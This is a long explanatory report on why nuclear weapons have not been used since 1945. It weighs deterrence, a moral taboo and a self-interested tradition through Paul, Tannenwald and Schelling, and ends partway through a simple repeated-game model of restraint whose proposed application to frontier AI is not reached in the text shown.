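# Nuclear Non-Use as a Self-Interested Tradition, and Whether Its Logic Could Restrain Frontier AI

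## What is the tradition of nuclear non-use?

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since. Political scientists call this practice the *tradition of non-use*. It concerns only firing the weapons at an enemy. Nuclear states have continued to test their weapons, threaten rivals with them and promise to defend allies with them. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), does not count any of these as use.

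Few people in the early nuclear age expected such a record. The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years. By the 1980s the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 weapons, and the states that owned them had extensive plans to use them. Tannenwald notes that armies rarely find a weapon useful once and then leave it unused the next time.

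If leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons out of horror at this one kind of weapon, their restraint offers little guidance in other fields. But if they refrained because use would have damaged their own position, similar reasoning might restrain rivals elsewhere, including developers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

### Opponents who could not strike back

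The usual explanation is *deterrence*, the idea that a state doesn't use nuclear weapons because it fears retaliation by the opponent or an ally of the opponent. Deterrence explains well why Washington and Moscow never used them against each other once both had large arsenals. It has much more trouble explaining their non-use in wars against *non-nuclear states*, those without nuclear weapons of their own.

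*Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (Paul 1995) counts ten significant wars up to 1991 between nuclear states and opponents without nuclear weapons: Korea, Algeria, Suez, Vietnam, the Middle East war of 1973, China's war with Vietnam in 1979, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the Falklands, Lebanon in 1982 and the Gulf War. The nuclear side did not always win. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam despite dropping conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshimas, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in defeat, but neither used nuclear weapons.

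In five of the ten wars Paul examines, the non-nuclear state was the attacker: China in Korea in 1950, North Vietnam in the 1960s and early 1970s, Egypt and Syria against Israel in 1973, Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, and Iraq against Israel in 1991. Governments that seriously expected a nuclear reply would have been unlikely to take that risk for limited gains, and Paul infers that they counted on the other side's restraint. He also cites a 1990 study by Geller of 393 international confrontations between 1946 and 1976, in which a defender's nuclear weapons had no apparent deterrent effect on non-nuclear challengers.

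Some of these wars are better evidence than others against deterrence as the explanation for non-use. The Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, backed China in the Korean War and later North Vietnam, so American presidents had some reason to fear Soviet retaliation. The Falklands and the Gulf are clearer cases, since neither Argentina nor Iraq had a nuclear-armed patron likely to fight for it. Tannenwald emphasizes the Gulf, where she judges that a small warhead used on Iraqi troops in open desert would have been militarily useful and killed few civilians. Iraq could not have responded with nuclear weapons of its own.

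Another possibility is that nuclear weapons were often of little use. Paul grants that they cannot achieve the objectives of many limited wars, and that tactical difficulties, the wishes of allies and pressure from third parties may all keep a commander from using them. A war in which no leader saw anything to gain from a nuclear strike is not evidence of restraint. The puzzle therefore rests on the cases in which somebody in government did see a gain. There were several, especially in the 1950s, when senior American officials talked openly about using the bomb in Korea and in the crisis over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu.

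### Deterrence, taboo, and a tradition kept out of self-interest

Two other explanations compete with deterrence. One is a *nuclear taboo*, a shared belief that nuclear use is wrong in itself, which rules it out before anyone weighs the consequences. The other is that leaders do weigh the consequences, and that these include more than enemy retaliation. A state that used a nuclear weapon would suffer a *reputational cost*, meaning that others would think worse of it or expect worse of it afterwards. It would also set a *precedent*, changing what others expect, or feel free to do, in later cases. Restraint based on these harms, apart from any retaliation by the target, is called *self-deterrence*. On this view, the tradition is a habit that states keep up partly because breaking it would damage their own interests.

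All three explanations fit the fact that nobody fired. They part company over a defenceless target.

| Explanation | What holds the leader back | What to expect when the target cannot retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation by the opponent or its ally | Use, wherever it promises a military gain |
| Nuclear taboo | Belief that use is wrong in itself | No use and no serious discussion of it, however large the gain |
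| Self-interested tradition | Harm that use would bring on the user through reputation, allies and precedent | Discussion, followed by restraint, unless the gain outweighs the harm |

Sixty or eighty years of non-use is evidence against deterrence as a complete explanation, because deterrence alone predicts that states would use nuclear weapons against defenceless targets, and they have not. This record doesn't distinguish the taboo from the self-interested tradition, since both predict non-use in ordinary cases. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what leaders said in private when they considered using nuclear weapons, or a case in which the stakes were enormous.

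The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* (2015), a commentary from an Australian policy institute, distinguishes a taboo, under which nuclear use is unthinkable, from a tradition, under which it is thinkable but violates a pattern that people value. The writer finds the case for a tradition stronger, partly because it is a more modest claim.

Scholars often leave out this middle position. Describing the field in an interview with IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, the political scientist Stacie Goddard named two theories of non-use. In the normative theory, policymakers hold back because the weapons are immoral, and in the rationalist theory they hold back because they risk retaliation. Neither theory fits well when a leader spares a defenceless enemy for fear of what allies will say, or of what other nuclear states will do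 in ten years' time. He is acting out of self-interest, but he does not fear retaliation by the enemy.

### The history of the idea

John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, brought the word "taboo" into discussion of nuclear weapons in October 1953, when he said that the government must somehow manage to "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". Dulles favoured nuclear weapons that commanders could use on the battlefield, and he evidently thought the inhibition against using them was real enough to obstruct him, only eight years after Hiroshima.

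Thomas Schelling, an American economist and strategist, gave the idea its theoretical form. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), as Paul quotes it, he traced the special status of atomic weapons to a powerful tradition of non-use, "a jointly recognized expectation that they may not be used". The expectation is jointly recognized because each side expects the other to hold back and knows that the other expects the same of it. Schelling added that it persists despite declarations of readiness to use the weapons, and even where using them would bring a tactical advantage. So the tradition as he first described it allowed for war plans and threats. It resembles a *convention*, a pattern that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, with or without an agreement.

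In a 1994 essay, Schelling argued that nuclear weapons differ from very large conventional ones mainly in how people perceive them. People regard nuclear weapons as unique and believe that no one could contain or limit their use once it began in a war. A nuclear warhead can be weaker than the largest conventional bombs, but firing it would still cross the same *bright line*, a boundary so clear that everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it.

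Schelling valued the tradition of nuclear non-use partly for what a state could one day convey by breaking it. In a passage that The Strategist reproduces, he argued that if a state ever did break the tradition, it should do so for something important, because the first detonation could carry a message of the utmost seriousness. To treat the weapons as merely efficient artillery before then might be "to waste an enormous asset of last resort". This reasoning is prudential, and someone who believed nuclear use to be wrong in itself would not argue this way.

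Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, examined non-use through *realism*, the school of international relations that explains what states do by their power and interests. His chapter, *Realist Perspectives on Ethical Norms and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Sagan 2004), appeared in a volume of religious and secular views on such weapons. Later scholars cite the chapter for its reading of non-use as a tradition. A realist can accept this reading because it requires only that leaders see they would be worse off if nuclear use became normal, even if they don't think it immoral.

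In 1995 Paul still called the unwritten rule against nuclear use a taboo, though he conceded that strict definitions of the word might not fully apply and that he was using it in a "figurative and loose sense". He gave the rule moral, legal and rational grounds together. By the time of *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he had settled on the word "tradition" and arranged the causes in an order. *Taboo or tradition?* (Paul, 2010) summarises this order. The effects of a nuclear attack are horrendous, which is a material fact. Because people know this, a state that launched such an attack would damage its reputation. The prospect of that loss leads nuclear states to deter themselves, and repeated self-deterrence has built up a tradition, which now acts as a partial restraint of its own.

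### Tradition or taboo?

Paul's 2010 article replied to Tannenwald, whose book makes the fullest case that a nuclear taboo exists. Paul admired her case studies but rejected the word *taboo* for what they showed. Anthropologists use it for a prohibition that people do not reason about. The sociologist Hutton Webster, whom Paul had quoted in 1995, described a taboo as a rule on which there is "no reflection", "no reasoning" and "no discussion". Governments do not treat nuclear weapons this way. Paul points out that nuclear states have military strategies that call for using them in certain circumstances, and that their leaders have considered it in many crises.

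A strict nuclear taboo would bar leaders from firing nuclear weapons, threatening to fire them, or preparing to. Only the bar on firing has held. Planning never stopped, and neither did threats, although according to Tannenwald they were more frequent in the 1940s and 1950s than later. For example, Paul cites press reports of a British warning to Saddam Hussein in March 2002 and of President Chirac's threat, in January 2006, of nuclear attack on states that sponsor terrorism.

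Tannenwald calls the taboo powerful but "not (yet) a fully robust prohibition". She claims that no explanation of non-use works without it, but not that it is the only cause or even the main one. In her view, norms seldom determine an outcome but make some actions more likely and others less so, and this one made nuclear use less likely by turning the bomb into an illegitimate weapon. According to H-Soz-Kult's review of *The Nuclear Taboo*, she dates the taboo's emergence to 1945–1962 and its consolidation to the decades after the Cuban missile crisis. The early stigma drew on comparisons with poison gas and on unease about using the bomb against Asians a second time.

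She objects that explanations from interest alone take the interests for granted. She agrees that American leaders thought about American interests, but argues that a developing taboo had helped to shape what they took those interests to be. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed that they would acquire nuclear weapons as simply the latest military technology. They no longer do, because their idea of what a normal, well-armed state possesses has changed. She adds that most non-nuclear states do not live in daily fear of nuclear attack, although they could not stop one.

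These observations are stronger evidence against the deterrence explanation than against Paul's. A small country may feel safe because it believes its neighbours think nuclear attack is immoral, or because it believes an attacker would be ruined diplomatically, and it would appear equally calm in either case. Paul has more difficulty answering the argument about where interests come from. Using the bomb would damage a state's reputation only if others, such as allies, voters and neutral governments, recoiled from it, and moral revulsion is the obvious reason they would. Even a wholly cynical leader's restraint may therefore depend on other people's moral beliefs.

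One partial answer is that an ally may object to nuclear use without any moral view of it, because it fears that the next bomb will fall closer to home. Survey evidence partly fits this answer. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, found that the American public had only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and that those who opposed it mainly feared the precedent. But they surveyed ordinary citizens, and the taboo thesis is largely about people in office.

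Paul's and Tannenwald's positions are closer than their dispute over the word "taboo" implies. Paul calls his account eclectic. Reputation is the primary cause, but moral ideas also play a part, if only because a state that used nuclear weapons would suffer moral condemnation, which would damage its reputation. In 1995 he warned that a state that broke the rule for anything less than a vital cause could face "the revulsion of generations to come". He gives the tradition only "partial credit" for the absence of nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states, and Tannenwald leaves room for luck. Knopf (2024), in *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, doubts that the existing explanations can fully account for the absence of nuclear war. He adds psychological ones, arguing that leaders need both a healthy fear of such a war and the hope that they can avoid it.

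Moral and strategic explanations of nuclear restraint differ on what could end it. Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, derive different predictions about the taboo's durability from each explanation. After comparing the taboo with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing, they judge it much more fragile than most analysts suppose. Paul has a similar worry. In his account, a strict taboo would hold whatever the circumstances, whereas states can alter a tradition if material and political pressures become strong enough. He thought in 2010 that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had begun to alter the tradition of non-use by widening the conditions for nuclear use to cover prevention, pre-emption and action against hostile regimes and terrorist groups.

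Reputation also restrains only states that value it. The great powers that have held most of the world's nuclear weapons since 1945 had a stake in a stable order and much standing to lose, and The Strategist suggests that the tradition may be largely a by-product of that arrangement. If so, a state with fewer options and less reputation to protect could find it much easier to break.

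## What would using a nuclear weapon cost the state that used it?

Paul explains non-use in six steps. Because nuclear weapons are so destructive, a state expects to be condemned if it uses one, and condemnation would damage its reputation. This prospect leads to self-deterrence, and repeated restraint creates the norm of non-use. Each step depends on the one before it, so a weakness in an early step affects all the later ones.

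### From destructive effects to an informal norm

A nuclear explosion over a city kills a very large number of people at once and leaves radiation that harms others for years. According to Paul, people began to grasp this after Hiroshima, but the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s impressed it on them much more strongly. A long conventional war can kill as many people as a nuclear strike and cause less horror, because the deaths are spread over time. Paul compares this to a large city that barely notices losing perhaps 50 people a day in separate road accidents but would be shocked by a single crash that killed 25.

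The same effects make the weapon less useful to the attacker. Radiation may contaminate the territory he wanted to win and drift over neutral or allied neighbours. The weapon's destructiveness therefore discourages its use by reducing the attacker's gains as well as increasing his losses.

Leaders expect foreign governments and publics to condemn the use of a nuclear weapon because they know what it does. The American diplomat George Ball, whom Paul quotes, predicted that the first nation to break the rule "would suffer universal condemnation". No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the prediction is untested, but Paul's theory requires only that leaders believe it.

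Condemnation then damages the attacker's reputation, and Paul divides this damage into poor images, wrong signals about intentions, and bad precedents. Disapproval causes only part of it. If a neighbouring government has no moral objection to the attack but concludes that the attacker is more aggressive than it had thought, it will still look for new weapons or a new protector, leaving the attacker worse off.

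Self-deterrence occurs when a leader weighs these losses against the military gain and decides against use. The historian John Lewis Gaddis traced "the origins of self-deterrence" in American policy between 1945 and 1958 in a 1987 essay that Tannenwald cites. Some of the best evidence that officials reason this way comes from wargames. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines declassified records of Cold War exercises in which senior American officials faced scenarios of possible nuclear war. The players decided against nuclear attacks partly to avoid retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025), they feared being seen as "warmongering".

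Nobody dies in a wargame, so players give up little by showing restraint. But these players had no foreign audience to impress, so their worry about reputation was probably sincere. A review of Pauly's article from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, lists the five explanations he tested: deterrence, practicality, precedent, reputation and ethics. The reviewer praised the data but found the results somewhat disappointing. The records are good evidence that officials thought about reputation, but because several motives appear together, they are much weaker evidence that reputation alone would have held officials back.

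Paul thinks that later leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons partly because their predecessors had done so and they wanted the practice to continue. He borrows a distinction from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen between a *logic of consequences*, in which people ask what an act will bring about, and a *logic of appropriateness*, in which they ask what someone in their position ought to do. Paul places reputation under the logic of consequences. As leaders continue to refrain, they also consider how a responsible nuclear state behaves, and the practice becomes an informal norm.

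The norm against nuclear use is informal because no treaty that the nuclear states have joined bans such use outright, and no authority is set up to punish it. Most of these states have made legal commitments against chemical and biological weapons, yet governments have broken those norms more often than the nuclear one. Paul attributes the difference to the larger consequences of nuclear use and to the small number of states that own the weapons. Because so few states own them, part of the record of non-use may reflect few opportunities rather than strong inhibition.

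### Who would impose the costs, and how soon

A state that used a nuclear weapon would first damage its own image. Foreign governments, newspapers and publics would condemn the attack within hours, and much of the blame would fall on the leader in person. Paul suggests that leaders fear becoming "political pariahs at home and abroad", and that one who ordered an attack casually might remain a dark figure in the history books. A bad image would harm the state mainly if it led to sanctions, lost votes in the United Nations, or governments that could no longer risk being seen cooperating with the attacker.

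A state that uses nuclear or chemical weapons does not always lose foreign support. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities in 1945 and within four years led a large alliance, although no one had yet come to expect restraint when it dropped the bombs. Iraq used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s, breaking a much older norm than the one against nuclear use, and lost little Western support at the time.

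It is even more doubtful that a leader's own voters would punish nuclear use. *Taboo or tradition?* cites Alexander Downes's study of attacks on civilians, which found that desperate democracies have targeted civilians and that their leaders faced few or no consequences. Downes concluded that voters turn against a war far more readily because they think it is unwinnable than because it kills many non-combatants. *Taboo or tradition?* also cites a December 2002 poll in which six in ten Americans accepted a nuclear response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons on American troops. Paul's mechanism therefore relies mainly on foreign audiences.

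Allied governments could do more serious damage, and do it during the war. A state that fights far from home needs airfields, ports, overflight rights and often allied troops, and its allies can withdraw any of these in days. They have self-interested reasons to object, such as fallout on their territory or a wider war in which they would be targets. They may also object before a weapon is used. In *Containing the Atom*, Pauly (2010) describes how Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington after President Truman told reporters in November 1950 that the atomic bomb was under active consideration for Korea.

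The loss of support extends beyond formal allies. Paul argues that nuclear attacks in Vietnam or Afghanistan would have hurt American and Soviet efforts to win the allegiance of smaller states. But the loss would be much greater for some states than for others. Britain in 1982 depended heavily on American goodwill, and Argentina's rulers counted on both superpowers to stop Britain from using nuclear weapons in the South Atlantic. A state with few friends that fights on its own border with its own supplies has much less support to lose.

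Using a nuclear weapon could lead to proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Paul reasons that once others had seen the weapons used to good effect, many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could decide that they needed a deterrent of their own. They would be protecting their own security, not trying to punish the user. Proliferation would take years. Before the 1973 war, Israeli planners estimated that the Arab states would need at least ten years to produce a bomb.

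Paul's argument about proliferation depends on the attack succeeding. If a nuclear strike failed to win the war, other governments might decide the bomb was not worth having, although they could still want one to deter the next attacker. Proliferation would also harm everyone, including the other nuclear states, so a selfish leader would count only the part of the harm that fell on the leader's own state.

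A state that used a nuclear weapon would set a precedent for others. Paul writes that this would give "powerful ammunition to other nuclear states" to act likewise in similar situations. They might do so, perhaps decades later and perhaps against a third country, and the first state would suffer only if the later attack hit it, its allies or something else it values. Goddard and Larkin classify this worry as a fear of future retaliation, which they think deters a state even when its current opponent can't strike back. How much weight a government should give to such a distant harm depends on how often it expects to face similar choices and how much it cares about later years.

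These consequences also differ in how certain they are. Damage to the state's image and objections from its allies are nearly sure to follow in some form, and soon enough to concern the leader who gives the order. Proliferation and a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons could do far more harm, but that harm is speculative and would probably fall on a later government.

### Reputation arbiters

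Someone has to persuade the world that nuclear use is an outrage before that outrage can hurt the state responsible. Paul assigns this role to *reputation arbiters*, people whose judgement affects what others think of a state, such as scientists, strategists, peace movements and the leaders of developing countries. They can't impose sanctions on a nuclear power or close its bases themselves, but they influence the people who can.

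Scientists could explain what fallout does to people far from the explosion, and strategists could argue that a small nuclear war would not stay small. Both arguments were about consequences, while peace movements argued that nuclear war was wrong, and they could embarrass governments at elections. Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had spread fallout over a wide area. His opinion carried weight because Washington and Moscow were competing for the support of countries like his.

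The arbiters are part of Paul's answer to Tannenwald's question of where a state's interests come from. If the harm a state suffers for using a nuclear weapon depends on the success of moral campaigners, that harm can also shrink when people stop listening to them.

Recent experience suggests that the arbiters' influence is broad but limited. Goddard and Larkin recount how a global network of activists helped mobilize 122 states behind the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which declares all nuclear weapons illegal because of their humanitarian effects. No nuclear state has joined it. The campaign increased the number of governments committed to condemning nuclear use, but most of them were neither allies nor major trading partners of the state most likely to use a nuclear weapon.

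### Esteem and resolve

The word *reputation* covers two things that can conflict. A state has *esteem* when others think well of it and regard it as responsible, and a reputation for *resolve* when others expect it to carry out its threats. A reviewer of Paul's book in *Contemporary Security Policy* observed that research on deterrence has mostly dealt with credibility, whereas Paul is more concerned with esteem, and that the decision-makers he studied most feared antagonizing other states.

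A state that used a nuclear weapon would lose esteem, but it would remove any doubt about its resolve. Non-use has the opposite effect. It reassures allies and neutrals, and perhaps enemies too. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) calls the underlying difficulty the "usability paradox". Nuclear weapons can deter only if there is some prospect of their use, but weapons that are easy to use could bring about highly immoral consequences.

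Paul found signs of this cost in two wars that non-nuclear states began. By 1973 Israel had, on one account, 20 to 25 nuclear weapons, and its leaders had hinted at them in public. President Sadat and his advisers judged that Israel would not use them to keep the Sinai, which it had occupied in 1967. Egypt therefore planned a limited attack in which its army would cross the Suez Canal, destroy the Israeli fortifications on the far bank and then go on the defensive. In 1982 Argentina's military government thought it highly improbable that Britain would turn to nuclear weapons if it began to lose the Falklands, because Britain would incur "the world's wrath".

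Paul relied partly on interviews with Egyptian and Argentine insiders in 1990, seventeen years after Egypt's war with Israel and eight years after Argentina's with Britain. By then it was easy to recall having been confident that nuclear weapons would not be used. Both governments also had a simpler reason for confidence, since neither was threatening its opponent's existence. Sadat expected restraint mainly because he was attacking occupied land and not Tel Aviv. The record of non-use was probably one reassurance among several.

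If enemies do count on restraint, the harm can extend beyond the occasional war. Paul suggests that the expectation encourages small-scale harassment, such as Pakistani activity in Indian Kashmir. The expectation also weakens a nuclear state's promise to protect its allies, since an attack on an ally threatens the protector less than an attack on the protector itself. The American failure in Vietnam and the Soviet failure in Afghanistan hurt both countries' credibility as superpowers.

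The harm to deterrence has limits, however. Goddard and Larkin distinguish the *cost* of nuclear retaliation, meaning the damage it would do, from its *credibility*, meaning how likely it seems. They cite the deterrence theorist Robert Powell, who argues that the more damage a war would do, the less credible a threat needs to be. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing its capital may deter a government from invading a nuclear state. A nuclear threat over distant islands is much less credible to begin with, and a long record of restraint weakens it further.

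Strategists who put most weight on credibility argue instead that a state must show it is willing to use nuclear weapons, even if the consequences would be catastrophic, to avoid having to use them. They think a reputation for restraint invites challenges that could end in nuclear use. Strategists who put most weight on the consequences of use think the weapons' existence alone is enough to deter opponents.

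A state can escape part of the dilemma by holding back in one kind of case and making threats in another. *Taboo or tradition?* describes the tradition as partially restraining states from using nuclear weapons for anything beyond "existential deterrence", the deterrence that comes simply from having them. A government can refrain from using them against non-nuclear opponents in limited wars and keep its esteem. Its threat to answer an attack that would destroy it can still be believed, though it gives up the ability to frighten anyone with nuclear threats over smaller matters.

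### What the great powers gained

Paul argues that a reputation for non-use also served two aims of American policy in the Cold War, keeping the peace through mutual deterrence and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that Soviet aims were similar. He calls non-use a partly "invented tradition", meaning a practice that people construct deliberately. Its purpose was to make the great powers' nuclear monopoly look legitimate. Other countries could more easily tolerate a few states having the bomb if those states never used it.

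The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, turned this into a bargain. Its non-nuclear members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear members agree in Article VI to pursue disarmament. Paul adds that the treaty contains an implicit promise not to attack non-nuclear members with nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have made that promise explicit, except toward a state that attacks them or their allies in alliance with a nuclear power. China promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

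A nuclear attack on a non-nuclear member of the NPT would show that these pledges are worthless and give the other members a reason to leave. *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* ranks preserving the tradition of non-use as equal in importance to extending the treaty.

Non-use may also have helped preserve the monopoly by making the bomb look less valuable. Paul expects the perceived value of having nuclear weapons to fall sharply as the norm strengthens. Governments have little reason to spend heavily on a weapon that nobody uses, unless they fear a rival will use it. The established nuclear states could then keep their status without facing many newcomers.

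Leaders did not necessarily hold back to protect this arrangement. People often benefit from a practice they adopted for other reasons, and the 1968 bargain cannot explain restraint in the 1950s. But the bargain does give even a cynical great power a reason to keep holding back. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, has no comparable stake in the treaty's survival.

### Do past acts shape what others expect?

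Apart from the destructive effects, everything in Paul's account assumes that governments draw lasting conclusions from what other states do. Some political scientists doubt this. Their arguments concern resolve, and were aimed mainly at leaders who fight over unimportant places to look tough.

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) draws on a finding in social psychology that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by the other person's character, and behaviour they welcome by the situation. Observers therefore tend to attribute an enemy's firmness to resolve and its retreat to circumstances, so an enemy seldom acquires a reputation for weakness. An ally can look unreliable but rarely earns a reputation for resolve, because observers welcome its firmness and dislike its retreat. Mercer tested the theory on European crises in the decade before the First World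 War and concluded that leaders should not fight for the sake of reputation.

Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), where he compared two views of how leaders judge a threat. They might look at whether the other side has kept its word before, or at whether it now has the power to act and enough at stake to want to. Press found that German leaders judging Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British leaders judging the Soviet Union in the crises over Berlin and Cuba, looked at current power and interests. Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass, yet Western officials took his threats more seriously as the Soviet arsenal grew.

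The most direct reply came from Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They objected that studies of crises miss much of reputation's effect, because potential challengers leave a state alone if it is known to stand firm, and no crisis occurs. Using statistics on a large number of disputes, they found that states which had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They also argued that past behaviour helps observers judge a state's interests, which weakens Press's contrast between the two. Statistics of this kind cannot show what the challengers were thinking, since a state may both back down and attract challenges because it is weak. But they make it difficult to maintain that past acts count for nothing.

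The dispute applies only partly to esteem, and Mercer's psychological theory even supports the fear of breaking the tradition. Most governments would dislike a nuclear attack and blame it on the attacker's character, but they welcome non-use and would attribute it to circumstances, such as the lack of a suitable target. If that is right, a state earns little credit for eighty years of restraint but could lose a great deal of esteem by a single attack, and Paul's account depends more on that loss than on the credit.

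Press's argument more seriously weakens the claim that one nuclear attack would license others. If leaders judge by current power and interests, a government tempted to use a nuclear weapon in twenty years will ask what it could gain and who could retaliate, and another state's earlier attack will matter little. On his view, the attacker would also lose less allied support, because allies that rely on it for defence would still need it afterwards. Proliferation, however, does not depend on judging anyone's character. A government need only notice that nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states do happen and that it cannot deter one.

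The sceptics do little to challenge the claim that using a nuclear weapon would damage a state's image. They argue that a powerful state with dependent allies would suffer less damage to its alliances, and they most doubt that its use would give other states licence to do the same. That last effect matters especially to Schelling, who sees the tradition as a set of shared expectations that a single use could upset.

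### When survival is at stake

Paul argues that leaders will break the tradition if they expect the benefits to outweigh the harms to their state. This is most likely when the state's survival is at stake, because the benefits are then enormous and the harms are smaller. A government that expects to lose its country has little reason to care what allies will think of it in ten years. Foreign governments may also forgive an attack they believe was the only alternative to destruction. Paul, who warns that nuclear use would cause lasting revulsion, makes an exception for use in a vital cause. Israel's leaders reportedly put their nuclear forces on alert in 1973, during a war that Egypt had planned to keep limited.

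The pressure can become severe well before a state faces extinction. Paul considers nuclear use possible if a state loses a large part of its territory, or if its leaders hope to end a war before the enemy destroys their army. He also worries that a new nuclear state that has not absorbed the tradition might use a nuclear weapon at the start of a war, in a stalemate, or when facing defeat.

New weapons could also reduce the costs. Goddard and Larkin argue that low-yield nuclear weapons with guidance accurate enough to hit specific targets could make nuclear use more likely, because using them would cost less and supposedly spare civilians. By Paul's reasoning, fewer deaths would bring less condemnation and so less damage to the user's reputation. But if allies and neutrals object to any nuclear explosion, whatever its size, as Schelling's bright line implies, a small one would cost its user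 almost as much as a large one.

Leaders also decide for themselves what counts as survival. President Putin, quoted by Goddard and Larkin, has warned that Russia will use nuclear weapons to protect "the existence of the Russian state, our sovereignty and independence". A state can lose some of its sovereignty and still exist, but a ruler who expects defeat to end his hold on power may see little difference.

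## How can precedent give a state its own reason to refrain?

The prospect of setting a precedent restrains a state only if the state expects to suffer from what follows. Thomas Schelling argued that a nuclear state should expect to suffer, and his argument depends on an idea about which limits on war can hold.

### Why "none" is easier to keep than "a few"

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) returned to his earlier view that perception, not explosive power, sets nuclear weapons apart. He asked what could be so awful about a nuclear depth charge fired at a submarine far out at sea, or a nuclear mine that closed a mountain pass to tanks, and answered that nuclear weapons are different by "established convention".

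A limit of this kind needs a boundary that both sides can find without discussing it, because enemies at war seldom negotiate the rules of fighting. Each has to infer the other's limits from its conduct. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) proposed a thought experiment in which several people separately write a rule limiting the use of nuclear weapons by size, target, number or anything else. They win a prize only if all the rules match. Schelling predicted that elaborate rules would have few matches or none, and that simple, all-or-nothing rules had the best chance of matching. He reported no results.

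Schelling returned to the point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. If the rule permits ten nuclear weapons, why not eleven, or a hundred? If commanders may fire them only at troops in the field, how close to a village may they fire? Once they have destroyed one uniquely important bridge, they will find a second target nearly as important, and then a third. "No nuclear weapons" raises none of these questions. Ruhl's *It's better to forget physics* (2020), a history of the early Cold War, links the idea of the tactical nuclear weapon to a small group of defence intellectuals who themselves called it "arbitrary".

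Other limits in war also depend more on differences of kind than of amount. During the Korean War the United States did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombers flew from North Korea. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria therefore touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. Sending a company of American infantry into a war would seem a deeper involvement than sending billions of dollars' worth of ammunition and fuel.

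Schelling's best example is the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings. Opponents of nuclear war feared it because it was less terrible than a larger bomb, so commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons. That would blur the *firebreak*, the strategists' name for the gap between conventional and nuclear war. Strategists worked out this argument in the early 1960s, and opponents of the bomb used it again in the 1970s, when President Carter postponed production. Schelling said the bomb stayed on the drawing board, but the Reagan administration later built some neutron warheads. He thought the argument valid, "whether or not it deserved to be decisive". Krepon, in *Tom Schelling, Mini-Nukes and the Nuclear Taboo*, recommended Schelling's lecture to readers more than ten years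 later, when low-yield weapons were again attracting interest.

The same reasoning counted against peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers had proposed using them to dig new river beds in northern Russia, a bypass canal for the Nile, and harbours in developing countries. Schelling thought the decisive objection was that such projects would accustom the world to nuclear explosions and so weaken the inhibition against using the weapons in war. He saw American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss, without argument, a 1970s scheme to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns.

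People sometimes compared the first use of a small nuclear weapon to "one little drink" for a recovering alcoholic. One drink does him little harm. But he can always tell whether he has kept a rule of no drinking, while a rule of drinking only a little makes him decide every evening how much is a little, when he is least able to judge.

Schelling's argument allows for other limits. According to the think tank CSBA, the strategist Herman Kahn thought that nuclear-armed enemies could in theory observe limits even within a nuclear war, such as sparing each other's homelands or cities. These limits are also all-or-nothing, so they fit Schelling's theory, but they weaken the claim that a war has no stopping place after the first nuclear explosion. Schelling had doubts about that claim too. The Heritage Foundation (2025) quotes him as saying that a nuclear war begun in one theatre would probably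 not grow into an intercontinental exchange.

His argument about precedent is consistent with this, because it also covers later wars. A nuclear strike that stayed small and won a battle might damage the tradition more than one that got out of control, since other governments would conclude that the weapons work.

### A simple model of the choice

A *repeated game* is a model in which the same parties face the same choice again and again, so what they do today affects their later choices. The game below, including its numbers, is an illustration invented for this report.

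Several states own nuclear weapons. Occasionally one of them is at war with an opponent that cannot retaliate, and it must decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. As long as no state has done so, each expects the others to refrain. After the first use, every state uses nuclear weapons whenever it benefits from doing so, and the tradition ends permanently.

A state that uses a weapon now gains *G*, its military advantage. It pays *R* at once in lost reputation. From the following year it also loses *L* every year, because it now lives among states that use nuclear weapons. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much next year counts compared with this year. At δ = 0.9, a loss of 10 next year counts as 9 today, and the same loss a year later counts as 8.1. Adding up all the later years gives δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which comes to δL/(1−δ). The state therefore refrains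 if

G ≤ R + δL/(1−δ)

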